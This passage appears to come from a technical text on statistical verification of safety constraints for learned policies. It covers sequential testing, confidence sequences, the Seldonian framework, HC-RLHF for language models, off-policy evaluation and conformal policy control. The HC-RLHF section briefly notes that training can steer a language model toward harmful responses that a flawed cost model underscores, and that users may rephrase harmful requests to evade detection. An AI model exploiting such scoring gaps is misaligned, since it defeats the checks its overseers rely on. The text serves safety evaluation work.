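Later experience fits this calculation. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND minimum. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. With three crashes, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

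This is strong evidence about serious crashes but weaker evidence about deaths alone, because the category combines deaths with serious injuries. The evidence also came from cars already driving without a human at the wheel. Waymo describes these statistics as a check after deployment and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a software release is ready.

### Bayesian verification

Belzner and Wirsing verify a policy with a posterior distribution instead of a confidence bound. Their two requirements, described earlier, are a satisfaction probability of at least p_req and a confidence of at least c_req. They begin with a uniform prior over the satisfaction probability, which is one minus the violation rate. After s satisfying episodes and v violations, the posterior is

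Beta(s + 1, v + 1),

a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density at x is proportional to x^s (1 − x)^v. Their confidence, c_sat, is the posterior probability that the satisfaction probability is above p_req.

After each episode, the procedure updates the counts and computes c_sat. It accepts the policy once c_sat reaches c_req and rejects it once 1 − c_sat reaches c_req. Otherwise it runs another episode.

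With no violations, c_sat is 1 − p_req^(s+1). For a required satisfaction probability of 85% and a required confidence of 98%, c_sat reaches 98.3% after 24 clean episodes, and the procedure accepts the policy. If one episode has a violation, the procedure needs at least 36 episodes to accept the policy. If two of the first three have violations, it rejects the policy.

For a single check at a planned number of episodes, this Bayesian method is almost the same as the exact binomial test. The posterior probability that the policy breaks the constraint equals the binomial test's error probability for the same number of violations and one more clean run. The binomial test therefore needs 25 clean runs where the Bayesian method needs 24. The important difference is that Belzner and Wirsing check after every episode.

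### Using confidence to guide training

Belzner and Wirsing also use c_sat during training, in an algorithm called Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES). At each iteration, the algorithm makes 20 slightly different copies of the policy's neural network and runs each for one episode. It then moves the policy toward changes that increased reward and away from changes that increased cost. The weight on reward is

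w = max(0, c_sat − c_req)/(1 − c_req),

and the weight on cost is 1 − w. With a required confidence of 98%, training considers only cost until c_sat exceeds 98%. At 99% the two have equal weight, and as c_sat approaches 100%, training concentrates on reward.

The first experiment, Particle Dance, requires an agent to stay as close as possible to a randomly moving particle without touching it. The agent controls its own acceleration and collides with the particle if the distance falls below 0.1. An episode of 50 steps satisfies the constraint if it has at most one collision or, in another version, at most four. The agent has to achieve this in 85% of episodes, with 98% confidence.

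Each training run lasted 60,000 episodes. After every 1,000 episodes, the policy was frozen and verified with up to 1,000 new ones. Over five training runs, the share of episodes that satisfied the constraint settled just above 85%, and c_sat stayed mostly above 98%. Verification results improved during training, but some later policies could still violate the constraint. The agent earned more reward in episodes where it broke the constraint, so it had an incentive to use up its allowed violations.

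In the second experiment, Obstacle Run, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid to reach a corner while an obstacle moved at random. The agent lost one unit of reward at each step. The collision limits were the same, but the agent had to meet them in 90% of episodes, again with 98% confidence. Verifying this takes at least 37 episodes within those limits. In five training runs of 20,000 episodes, the agent easily exceeded the requirement, because the fastest route also gave the obstacle less time to hit the agent.

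Belzner and Wirsing compared SNES on Particle Dance with a simpler version that sets w from the observed satisfaction rate and ignores confidence. Over 12 repetitions, the simpler version satisfied the constraint more often than necessary and earned less reward than SNES. They attribute SNES's better results to its use of confidence, but the two formulas also give very different values of w for the same data. If 86% of 10,000 episodes satisfy an 85% requirement, w is almost 0.9 under SNES and only 0.07 under the simpler rule. A steeper rule without Bayesian calculation might have done as well.

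### Counts from a changing policy

During training, SNES computes its confidence from episodes of all earlier versions of the policy, and those episodes came from altered copies rather than the policy itself. The confidence therefore does not measure the current policy. Suppose the policy satisfies the constraint in 95% of the first 9,000 episodes, then gets worse and satisfies it in only 60% of the next 1,000. The combined rate is still 91.5%, and c_sat is almost 100% for an 85% requirement.

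Confidence estimated during training can also be too low. In Obstacle Run, the early policies often broke the constraint, and their violations kept the estimate low after the policy had improved. Verifying the frozen policy separately gave a higher confidence. Belzner and Wirsing warn that estimates made during training therefore need careful interpretation, and note that verifying a frozen policy avoids this problem.

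The same issue affects a fleet that receives software updates. Waymo approves releases individually, so a total over years of driving describes the fleet's history better than it describes the latest release. A team can combine data from several versions only if it has reason to believe the changes did not increase the risk.

### Checking after every run

A team that keeps checking results and stops a test early to approve a policy may approve it wrongly, because each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky series of runs. Stopping early to reject a policy cannot cause a false approval.

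Suppose the operator computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and approves the policy as soon as the bound is within the 5% limit. The table shows how often this procedure approves a policy whose true violation rate is just above 5%.

| Runs so far | Chance that the operator has approved the policy |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 181 | 12% |
| 286 | 15% |

If the operator keeps adding runs until the policy passes, the probability that a policy exactly at the limit will pass approaches 100%. The observed violation rate gets closer to the true rate, but the bound's margin also shrinks. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the size of random fluctuations, the difference between the two rates will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. Repeating the whole 59-run test until the policy passes has a similar effect. A policy at the limit has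 a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

Belzner and Wirsing's procedure has this problem too. A policy that satisfies the constraint in just under 85% of episodes has a 2.0% chance of passing at episode 24, the first opportunity. That uses the entire error allowance, and by episode 57 the chance that the policy has passed is 4.8%. In the experiments, the limit of 1,000 verification episodes stopped the procedure from running indefinitely, but it did not restore the 2% error rate.

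The same mistake has appeared in tools for statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties from simulated runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* points out that several published correctness proofs rely on each interval being valid by itself and ignore that the data determine when sampling stops. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval for a fixed number of runs but classifies as unsound a version that stops once the interval is narrow enough. Such a rule can introduce bias even though it does not look for a favorable result. The interval is narrower when the observed rate is near zero, so a trial that happens to have few violations stops sooner.

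### What the Bayesian guarantee still covers

Bayesian statisticians can reply that the posterior does not depend on the reason for stopping. If policies were drawn from the uniform prior, at least 98% of those accepted with 98% confidence would satisfy the constraint, however often the team checked. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* (Gandy, 2009) makes a similar distinction for tests based on simulation. A prior makes it possible to limit the average error, while Gandy's method limits the error for every value of the unknown probability.

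The average is reassuring only if the prior is realistic, and a uniform prior describes trained policies poorly. Training for reward under a constraint tends to produce policies near the limit, as in Particle Dance. Suppose a policy must satisfy the constraint in at least 85% of episodes, and half of all trained policies satisfy it in 86% while the other half satisfy it in 84%. The probability of completing 24 episodes without a violation is 2.7% for the first kind and 1.5% for the second. Of the policies accepted after 24 such episodes, 36% miss the requirement, although the calculation with a uniform prior puts the probability of missing it at only 1.7%. A team could use records from earlier training runs to choose a better prior, but its guarantee would still be an average over that prior.

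### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence, mentioned earlier, remains valid however often the team checks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals CI₁, CI₂, … such that

P(the true value lies in CI_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary procedure guarantees this coverage separately for each t. Howard and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to requiring coverage of at least 1 − δ at every stopping time, including those the team chooses by looking at the data. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

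A gambling argument shows how to construct one for violation rates. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each run, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were exactly at the limit p. A gambler who expects a lower rate q can place bets that multiply the money by

- q/p after a run with a violation, and
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a clean run.

On average, the gambler's money stays the same if the true rate is p and decreases if the true rate is higher. In both cases, Ville's inequality, which also supported Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units to at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every run and approve the policy as soon as the money reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever approving a policy that breaks the limit.

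The choice of q determines how the test treats violations. A gambler can also split the starting money among many values of q, an approach statisticians call a mixture. The table gives the number of runs needed to approve a policy under a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

| Where the gambler places the money | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on q = 0 | 59 | Never | Never |
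| All on q = 1% | 73 | 113 | 153 |
| Evenly over rates from 0% to 5% | 88 | 134 | 174 |
| Evenly over rates from 0% to 100% | 158 | 210 | 254 |
| *Fixed number of runs, for comparison* | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The first row is the ordinary 59-run test. Checking the results after every run is harmless because a single violation loses all the money and ends the test.

The second row is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It suits a policy whose true violation rate is about 1%, which will eventually pass, after about 122 runs on average. But at true rates above about 2.5%, these bets lose money in the long run, so an acceptable policy with a rate of 3% may never pass. Dividing the money among bets on many rates solves this problem but requires more runs when the policy is very good.

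### The uniform mixture

The fourth row is the uniform mixture, which Robbins and Lai studied in the 1970s. Averaging the gambler's money over all values of q gives a short formula. After S violations in n runs, the money equals

1/((n + 1) · b(n, p, S)),

where b(n, p, S) is the binomial probability of exactly S violations. Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use this formula as a stopping rule. Sampling ends when (n + 1) · b(n, p, S) ≤ δ, and the decision depends on whether the observed rate is below or above p. With no violations, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the condition is (n + 1) · 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. At n = 157 the left side is 0.0503, and at n = 158 it is 0.048, so the test requires 158 clean runs.

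This simple mixture lets the test also confirm that a policy is unsafe, but it is wasteful for a safety test because it puts 95% of its initial weight on violation rates above the limit. For a threshold of 5% and an error allowance of 0.1%, Ding and colleagues calculated that a policy exactly at the threshold had about a 0.0045% probability of being classified as below it over 50,000 runs. This is the error that matters for approval, and its probability is less than a twentieth of the allowance. Restricting the mixture to rates below the limit, as in the third row, reduces the requirement from 158 clean runs to 88 while keeping the 95% guarantee.

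A team can also report a bound without choosing a limit first. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) sets the upper bound at the largest p for which b(n, p, S) = δ/(n + 1). Since all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, the team can keep the lowest one so far. If the robot completes 158 runs without a fall and then falls on the next one, the earlier bound of 5% remains valid. The team should still investigate several falls in quick succession, because the surface may have changed, in which case the runs no longer share one violation rate.

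The same approach works for constraints on expected cost, where each run gives a number rather than a yes or no. For costs between 0 and 1, a formula by Howard and colleagues implies a two-sided 95% margin of

0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05))/t)

around the average after t runs. At 1,000 runs this is 0.065, compared with 0.043 for a two-sided Hoeffding interval at a sample size fixed in advance. Howard and colleagues also give a version that adapts to the observed variance, which is narrower when most runs cost almost nothing.

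### Planning when to look

A team that does not need to check after every run can reduce the cost by planning a few checks and dividing the error allowance among them. For a 5% limit, it might give each of two checks an allowance of 2.5%:

- After 72 runs, approve the policy if there are no violations.
- Otherwise continue to 142 runs, and approve it if there are at most two.

By the union bound, the total chance of approving a policy that breaks the limit is at most 5%. A policy with a 1% violation rate passes 85% of the time, and the test takes 108 runs on average. The fixed test that allows two violations in 124 runs passes such a policy slightly more often, 87% of the time, but takes all 124 runs unless a third violation ends it early. Gandy's method extends this idea to checks after every run, with a "spending sequence" that specifies how much of the error allowance the test has used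 by each point.

Robotics researchers have begun to use sequential tests to compare policies. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator sets an error rate and a maximum number of trials, and the test can stop after any pair of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential tests used 25% to 35% fewer simulations than fixed batches. These savings came from comparing two policies. When a policy is tested against a fixed limit, the saving will depend on how far the policy is from that limit.

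A team running a sequential test needs a plan for policies that remain undecided. Under Ding and colleagues' rule, the test has at most a δ probability of ever reaching a decision on a policy exactly at the limit, so it will probably continue until the team runs out of time or money. Forcing a decision at that point, for example by comparing the observed rate with the limit, removes the guarantee. If the team instead withholds approval, the chance of approving an unsafe policy stays below δ, but some acceptable policies will not be approved.

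## Verifying a policy with reused data or data from another policy

The 59-run test works for one policy that the team chose before the test began. Most projects produce many candidate policies, such as versions saved during training or trained with different settings. New runs are expensive, so a team may want to reuse test data or evaluate a new policy with data from an old one. Either practice can invalidate a confidence bound unless the calculation accounts for it.

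### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose a team trains 20 policies, all with violation rates just above the 5% limit, and tests each one in 59 separate runs. Each policy has a 4.8% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.95⁵⁹)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the team deploys whichever policy passes, that policy will probably break the limit, even though each test was valid at 95% confidence.

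Selection also distorts estimates. If all 20 policies have a violation rate of 5% and the team runs each one 100 times, the policy with the fewest violations will have 1.4 on average, for an estimated rate of 1.4%. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and cost critics have the same bias.

The team can correct for selection with a union bound. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 20 leaves 0.25% per policy, which raises the number of clean runs each policy needs from 59 to 117. The 20 tests then take up to 2,340 runs, and a good policy with a violation rate of 1% passes 31% of the time instead of 55%.

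Another remedy, which needs fewer runs, is to choose a policy with one set of runs and test it with a new set. With 59 runs per candidate for the choice and 59 new ones for the winner, the team needs 1,239 runs in total. The choice cannot bias the final test, because the team makes it before seeing the new runs.

### A held-out test that can return no policy

The Seldonian framework builds this separation into the learning algorithm. It grew out of a method for high-confidence policy improvement that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015, and a 2019 article in *Science* presented it to researchers in other fields. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, took the name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They require an algorithm a, which receives random data D, to satisfy

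Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is a measure of undesirable behavior that the user chooses. For the ledge, g could be the violation rate minus 0.05.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the usual steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
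4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The right to refuse is essential. If every candidate is unsafe, an algorithm that always has to return one will return an unsafe policy.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the insulin dose before a meal, and the data came from an initial treatment policy. The new policy was not allowed to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed one in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

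Under the guarantee, every refusal counts as a safe result. This is reasonable for the robot, which can stay on the long route, but not for a system that falls back on an unsafe older policy.

It also doesn't mean that 95% of the returned policies are safe. Suppose 1,000 teams each apply the 59-run test to one candidate, and 900 of the candidates have a violation rate of 6% while the other 100 have a rate of 1%. About 23 of the unsafe policies and 55 of the safe ones will pass, so about 30% of the approved policies exceed the limit.

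When a candidate policy fails the test, a team will usually want to retrain and try again. If it reuses the held-out data each time, it is again choosing among many candidates. It can plan for up to 20 attempts by dividing the error allowance by 20, provided that it learns only that the candidate failed each time. If it studies the failures and trains on them, the held-out data become training data and the calculation no longer applies.

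### High-confidence safety for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. The model receives a prompt and generates a response, so each episode has a single step. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer.

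Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), extends an earlier approach that collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. The judgments of harm train a cost model C. For a prompt x, it predicts that annotators will consider response y more harmful than response y′ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)))).

The safety requirement is that the language model's average cost must not exceed a threshold τ.

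HC-RLHF splits the available prompts into a training set and a safety set. During training, it maximizes reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, subject to a pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The additional term gives the candidate a margin so that it is likely to pass the later test. Its size is

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of prompts in the safety set, and t_B and t_n are the (1 − δ) quantiles of Student's t-distribution for samples of those sizes. Chittepu and colleagues found that the factors 4 and 2 worked well in practice. The term is larger than an ordinary confidence margin because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

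The trained model then responds to the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the responses. From their average C̄ and standard deviation s, the test computes

U = C̄ + t_n s/√n

and returns the model if U is at most τ. (The printed algorithm compares the raw scores with zero, which is correct only for τ = 0.) With 4,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3, the margin is 0.06. For τ = 0, a model with an average cost of −0.10 passes and one with −0.05 fails.

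The training margin is much wider than the test margin. For a batch of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, so training targets an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, while the test requires an average only a fiftieth of a standard deviation below it.

By the main theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. Returning such a model requires the test's upper bound to fall below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. The proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate, because the safety prompts were not used in training.

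The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is approximately true for large samples, but rare responses with very high costs can make the approximation inaccurate. Suppose 9,999 responses in 10,000 have a cost of −0.01 and one has a cost of 200. The true average is 0.01, just above a threshold of zero, but a sample of 4,000 prompts will include no high-cost response 67% of the time, and the model will then pass the test. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution. But if costs lie between −20 and 20, its margin for 4,000 prompts is 0.68.

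### What the HC-RLHF experiments establish

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with the earlier approach by training three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses, as measured by the cost model. When both methods gave safe responses, HC-RLHF's response scored higher on the reward model 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

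GPT-4o mini also compared responses from the two versions of Llama on 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged HC-RLHF more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. If neither method were better on harmlessness, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than for helpfulness.

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts, resampled each time. None of the models exceeded the threshold. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the 10% that the theorem allows. A method with a 5% failure rate would have a 21% chance of passing all 30 trials.

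All 30 candidates passed the safety test. The experiment therefore shows that pessimistic training produced candidates within the limit, but not whether the test would reject an unsafe one. A better experiment would include candidates with average costs slightly above τ and count how often the test approves them.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama with five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while the earlier method failed at −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial. A method that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five trials 17% of the time.

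A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns the score of a learned cost model. If the cost model gives low scores to some harmful responses, training can push the language model toward those responses. Testing on new prompts will not reveal the error, because the same cost model scores the answers. A held-out test of harm itself would need people to judge the new responses.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. The comparisons determine only differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well and could turn a passing model into a failing one. The earlier approach added training terms that raised the costs of harmful responses and lowered those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

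The requirement applies only to the average, so even with a perfect cost model, a model that causes severe harm in rare cases can still pass. The theorem also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) also combines human preferences with a held-out test, but its test concerns a policy's performance when the true reward function is unknown.

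### Judging a new policy on old data

The held-out test for a language model uses new responses to recorded prompts. A robot may not be able to try a new policy safely, so its operator may want to evaluate the policy with records of an old one, which is called off-policy evaluation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this as a check before deployment. A narrow confidence interval in a good range supports deployment, and a wide one means the data are insufficient to decide.

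Importance weighting corrects for the difference in how often two policies take each action. If the old policy π₀ takes action a with probability π₀(a) and the new policy π takes it with probability π(a), each recorded cost of a receives the weight π(a)/π₀(a). The average of the weighted costs is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost.

Suppose the robot's old policy took the ledge in 10% of episodes, and 1,000 records include 100 crossings and ten falls. The new policy would take the ledge in 40% of episodes, so each crossing receives a weight of 4 and each trip on the long route a weight of 2/3. The estimated violation rate is 10 × 4/1,000, or 4%, which is within the operator's limit.

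This estimate also needs a confidence bound. The weighted cost of an episode can be as high as 4, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 15 percentage points and a 95% upper bound of 19%. The analyst can get a tighter bound because the long route has no falls. The exact binomial bound for ten falls in 100 crossings is 16.4%, and 40% of that gives an upper bound of 6.5%. Neither 19% nor 6.5% is low enough to approve the new policy.

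If the old policy had never taken the ledge, no weight could correct for the missing data. Data from a cautious policy are therefore least useful for judging a riskier one.

### Why long episodes are a problem

When an episode has many decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = ∏ π(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t), with the product running over steps t = 1 to H.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps, and the new policy chooses the first action 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. An episode that contains only the first action has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, while one with 25 of each has a weight of about 0.36.

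Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible weight, so it would require about 50 billion episodes to estimate a violation rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and would require about 250,000. But the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. The average squared weight is 1.04⁵⁰, or about 7, for 50 steps and about 330 million for 500. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a lower bound showing that, under some additional assumptions, exponential growth is unavoidable for this estimator.

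Larger differences between policies cause problems much sooner. Suppose the new policy always chooses the first action in a ten-step task. On average, only one recorded episode in 1,024 will match it, and the rest get zero weight. With 500 records, there is a 61% chance that none matches, in which case the estimated violation rate is zero however dangerous the new policy is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this "curse of horizon" with the same kind of comparison, and points out that a moderately large data set from a random policy should contain enough information to evaluate any policy.

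Such errors also appear in experiments with a single decision. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) tested importance weighting as a safety check on recommendation policies, some of which used actions missing from the records. The check accepted more than 30% of the unsafe policies in one setting and rejected almost every policy, safe or not, in another.

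Some methods try to reduce the variance by using fewer ratios. Per-decision weighting multiplies the cost at each step only by the ratios up to that step, and stationary weighting compares how often the two policies visit each state. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that neither method always has lower variance than ordinary importance weighting in finite-length episodes, and gives conditions under which the reduction in variance is exponential.

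A model of the environment can help more. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that efficient methods exist when the records include every state that affects later outcomes. On the ledge, an analyst can estimate θ from all recorded ledge steps, whichever policy took them, and calculate the new policy's fall probability. This calculation can be wrong if the records omit something relevant, such as whether the ledge was wet. According to *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), confidence bounds for off-policy estimates are still "relatively underdeveloped".

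### Limiting how far a policy can change

The weights become large when the new policy is very different from the old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore limit the difference and use old data to decide how large it can be. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π that nobody has tested. For a situation x, it uses the policy

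π_β(a|x) ∝ min(π(a|x), β π₀(a|x)),

where β caps the likelihood ratio and the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose the operator again lets the robot pick its route at random in each episode. The safe policy takes the ledge 10% of the time and the optimized policy 80%. With β = 1, the two values before rescaling are min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.1 for the ledge and min(0.2, 0.9) = 0.2 for the long route, so the robot takes the ledge 33% of the time. This share rises to 50% for β = 2 and 80% for β = 8.

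The robot does not have to calculate these probabilities in advance. It can use rejection sampling, which draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability

min(1, β π₀(a|x)/π(a|x)).

If it rejects the action, it draws another. For β = 1.68, it accepts the ledge 21% of the time and the long route every time, so the ledge makes up 46% of accepted actions. It needs 2.7 draws per decision on average. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy can be more efficient.

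This procedure is especially useful for language models and other systems with too many possible outputs to list. But the model has to generate a complete output before rejecting it. A robot cannot reject a whole episode this way, because it has already taken the actions by the time it knows the episode's weight. The method therefore suits single decisions, or sequences that the system can generate in full before acting.

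### How old data set the cap

The method for choosing β extends conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. Conformal risk control adjusts a setting, such as how many labels a classifier includes in its answer, so that the average loss stays below a limit α. It evaluates each value of the setting on n past cases and adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss B. The adjusted average is

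(total loss on the past cases + B)/(n + 1).

With 99 cases, a limit of 5% and losses between 0 and 1, the total loss can be at most 4. The standard proof requires that no case's loss rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

That condition does not hold for policies, because changing β changes how often the agent takes an action and not how harmful the action is. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the smallest β and increase it until the adjusted, weighted average

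(Σ w_i ℓ_i + w_max B)/(Σ w_i + w_max)

would exceed α. Here ℓ_i is the recorded loss, w_i is its importance weight under π_β, and w_max is the largest weight that the next action could have. The search stops at the first value that fails, even if a larger β would pass.

In the robot's 1,000 records, with 100 crossings and ten falls, a ledge share of q gives each crossing a weight of 10q. The requirement is

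(10 × 10q + 10q)/(1,000 + 10q) ≤ 0.05,

which allows a ledge share of up to 46% and a cap of β = 1.68. If θ is really 0.02, the robot then falls in 4.4% of episodes.

The theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where ε measures how much the cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration observation replaces another. If this change averages 2%, the guarantee for a 5% limit is only 6.9%. A designer who needs the average loss to stay below 5% would therefore have to choose a smaller α.

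The proof also requires a starting policy whose expected loss is at most α, a stable mix of situations, and exact weights. After several rounds of updates, computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the data, which takes too long. The experiments instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

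### An average guarantee or a high-confidence one

Conformal policy control guarantees that the limit is met on average over possible calibration data sets and future decisions, so the policy chosen from one particular data set may still break it. A Seldonian algorithm bounds the probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit.

The difference can be large, as the table shows for θ = 0.02 and 100 recorded crossings with different numbers of falls. The high-confidence rule uses the exact 95% binomial bound on the risk of a fall during a crossing.

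| Falls in the records | Ledge share, conformal rule | Actual fall rate | Ledge share, high-confidence rule | Actual fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 6.9% | 43% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 56% | 5.4% | 36% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 46% | 4.4% | 31% | 2.9% |
| 12 | 39% | 3.7% | 27% | 2.6% |

Across all such data sets, the conformal rule leads to an average fall rate of 4.9%, just within the limit. But in 37% of them, it selects a policy that exceeds the limit. The high-confidence rule does so in only 3%, but it uses the ledge less.

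As with soft-robust planning, an average guarantee suits an operator with separately calibrated robots at many sites better than one with a single robot. Prinster and colleagues say that neither type of guarantee is always better. They stress that their method can make an unsafe policy acceptable by limiting how often it departs from the safe one, whereas a Seldonian test can only approve or reject the policy.

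### Experiments with conformal control

Prinster and colleagues first tested their extension of conformal risk control on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to almost 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4o had divided the answers into separate claims. The method kept claims whose confidence score was above a threshold and limited the average share of false claims among those it kept. A stricter threshold can increase this share. For example, if an answer has one true and one false claim, removing the true one raises the share from 50% to 100%.

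Over 25 random divisions of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit for each of 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%. On average, the method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative was more cautious partly because it gives a high-confidence guarantee. This experiment did not involve choosing a policy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also decided which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers.

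The next experiment tested policy control in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to learn from. The three data sets covered the movement of a robot arm, noise from an airfoil and the use of medical services. The program tended to choose examples its model was uncertain about, but these were more likely to break an artificial constraint the researchers had added. It started with 48 examples, set aside a fifth of them for calibration and chose ten more.

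The method kept the violation rate at the 20% limit while reducing prediction error. In some cases, its error was lower than without the constraint. This may be partly because the researchers added more noise to the labels of examples that broke the constraint.

In the most demanding test, a language model with 14 million parameters generated sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. The task imitated the design of biological molecules. A sequence scored well if it contained four hidden patterns, but certain pairs of neighboring tokens made it invalid. The researchers trained the model on its best results for up to 20 rounds.

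Without control, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept this share near the chosen limit while scores continued to improve. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better scores than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. Such a loose limit can be useful here because a violation only wastes an attempt. The experiment provides little evidence about limits of 5% or less, where data from a cautious starting policy may contain too few violations to set the cap accurately.

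On a two-dimensional problem with a violation limit of 40%, a standard optimizer exceeded the limit at all three settings tested. Adding conformal policy control kept the violation rate well below 40% and gave similar or better results.

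## Simulators with uncertain parameters, rare violations and changed conditions

With a simulator, the operator can run the new policy as often as needed without real accidents, which avoids the problems of weighting old data. But running many simulations is not evidence that the simulator matches the real environment.

Suppose the operator estimates θ = 0.01 from one slip in 100 real steps and simulates a million ledge crossings with that value. The robot falls in about 4.9% of them, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. If θ on the real ledge is 0.02, the robot will fall in 9.6% of crossings. Simulating 100 million crossings would shrink the standard error to 0.002 points but leave the 4.7-point gap unchanged, because simulated crossings add no information about θ beyond what the 100 real steps provide. More runs reduce simulation error, which comes from the finite number of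 runs, but not parameter error, which comes from using the wrong θ.

For the ledge, the operator can simulate the worst plausible case by setting θ to its 95% upper bound of 0.047. A passing result could be wrong because θ is above its bound or because the simulated runs were lucky, and by the union bound, the total error probability is at most the sum of the two. The operator can easily simulate enough runs for 99.9% confidence, which keeps the total error probability to at most 5.1%.

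When there are many parameters, the worst combination may be unknown. For example, a wind that pushes a drone toward an obstacle on one part of its route may push it away from an obstacle on another part.

### Testing under many parameter values

The operator can instead test the policy under parameter values drawn at random:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Draw N sets of parameter values independently from a distribution that describes the places or conditions in which the robot may work.
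3. Check whether the policy's violation rate is within the limit under each set.
4. If it passes every time, compute an upper confidence bound on the share of the distribution under which it would fail.

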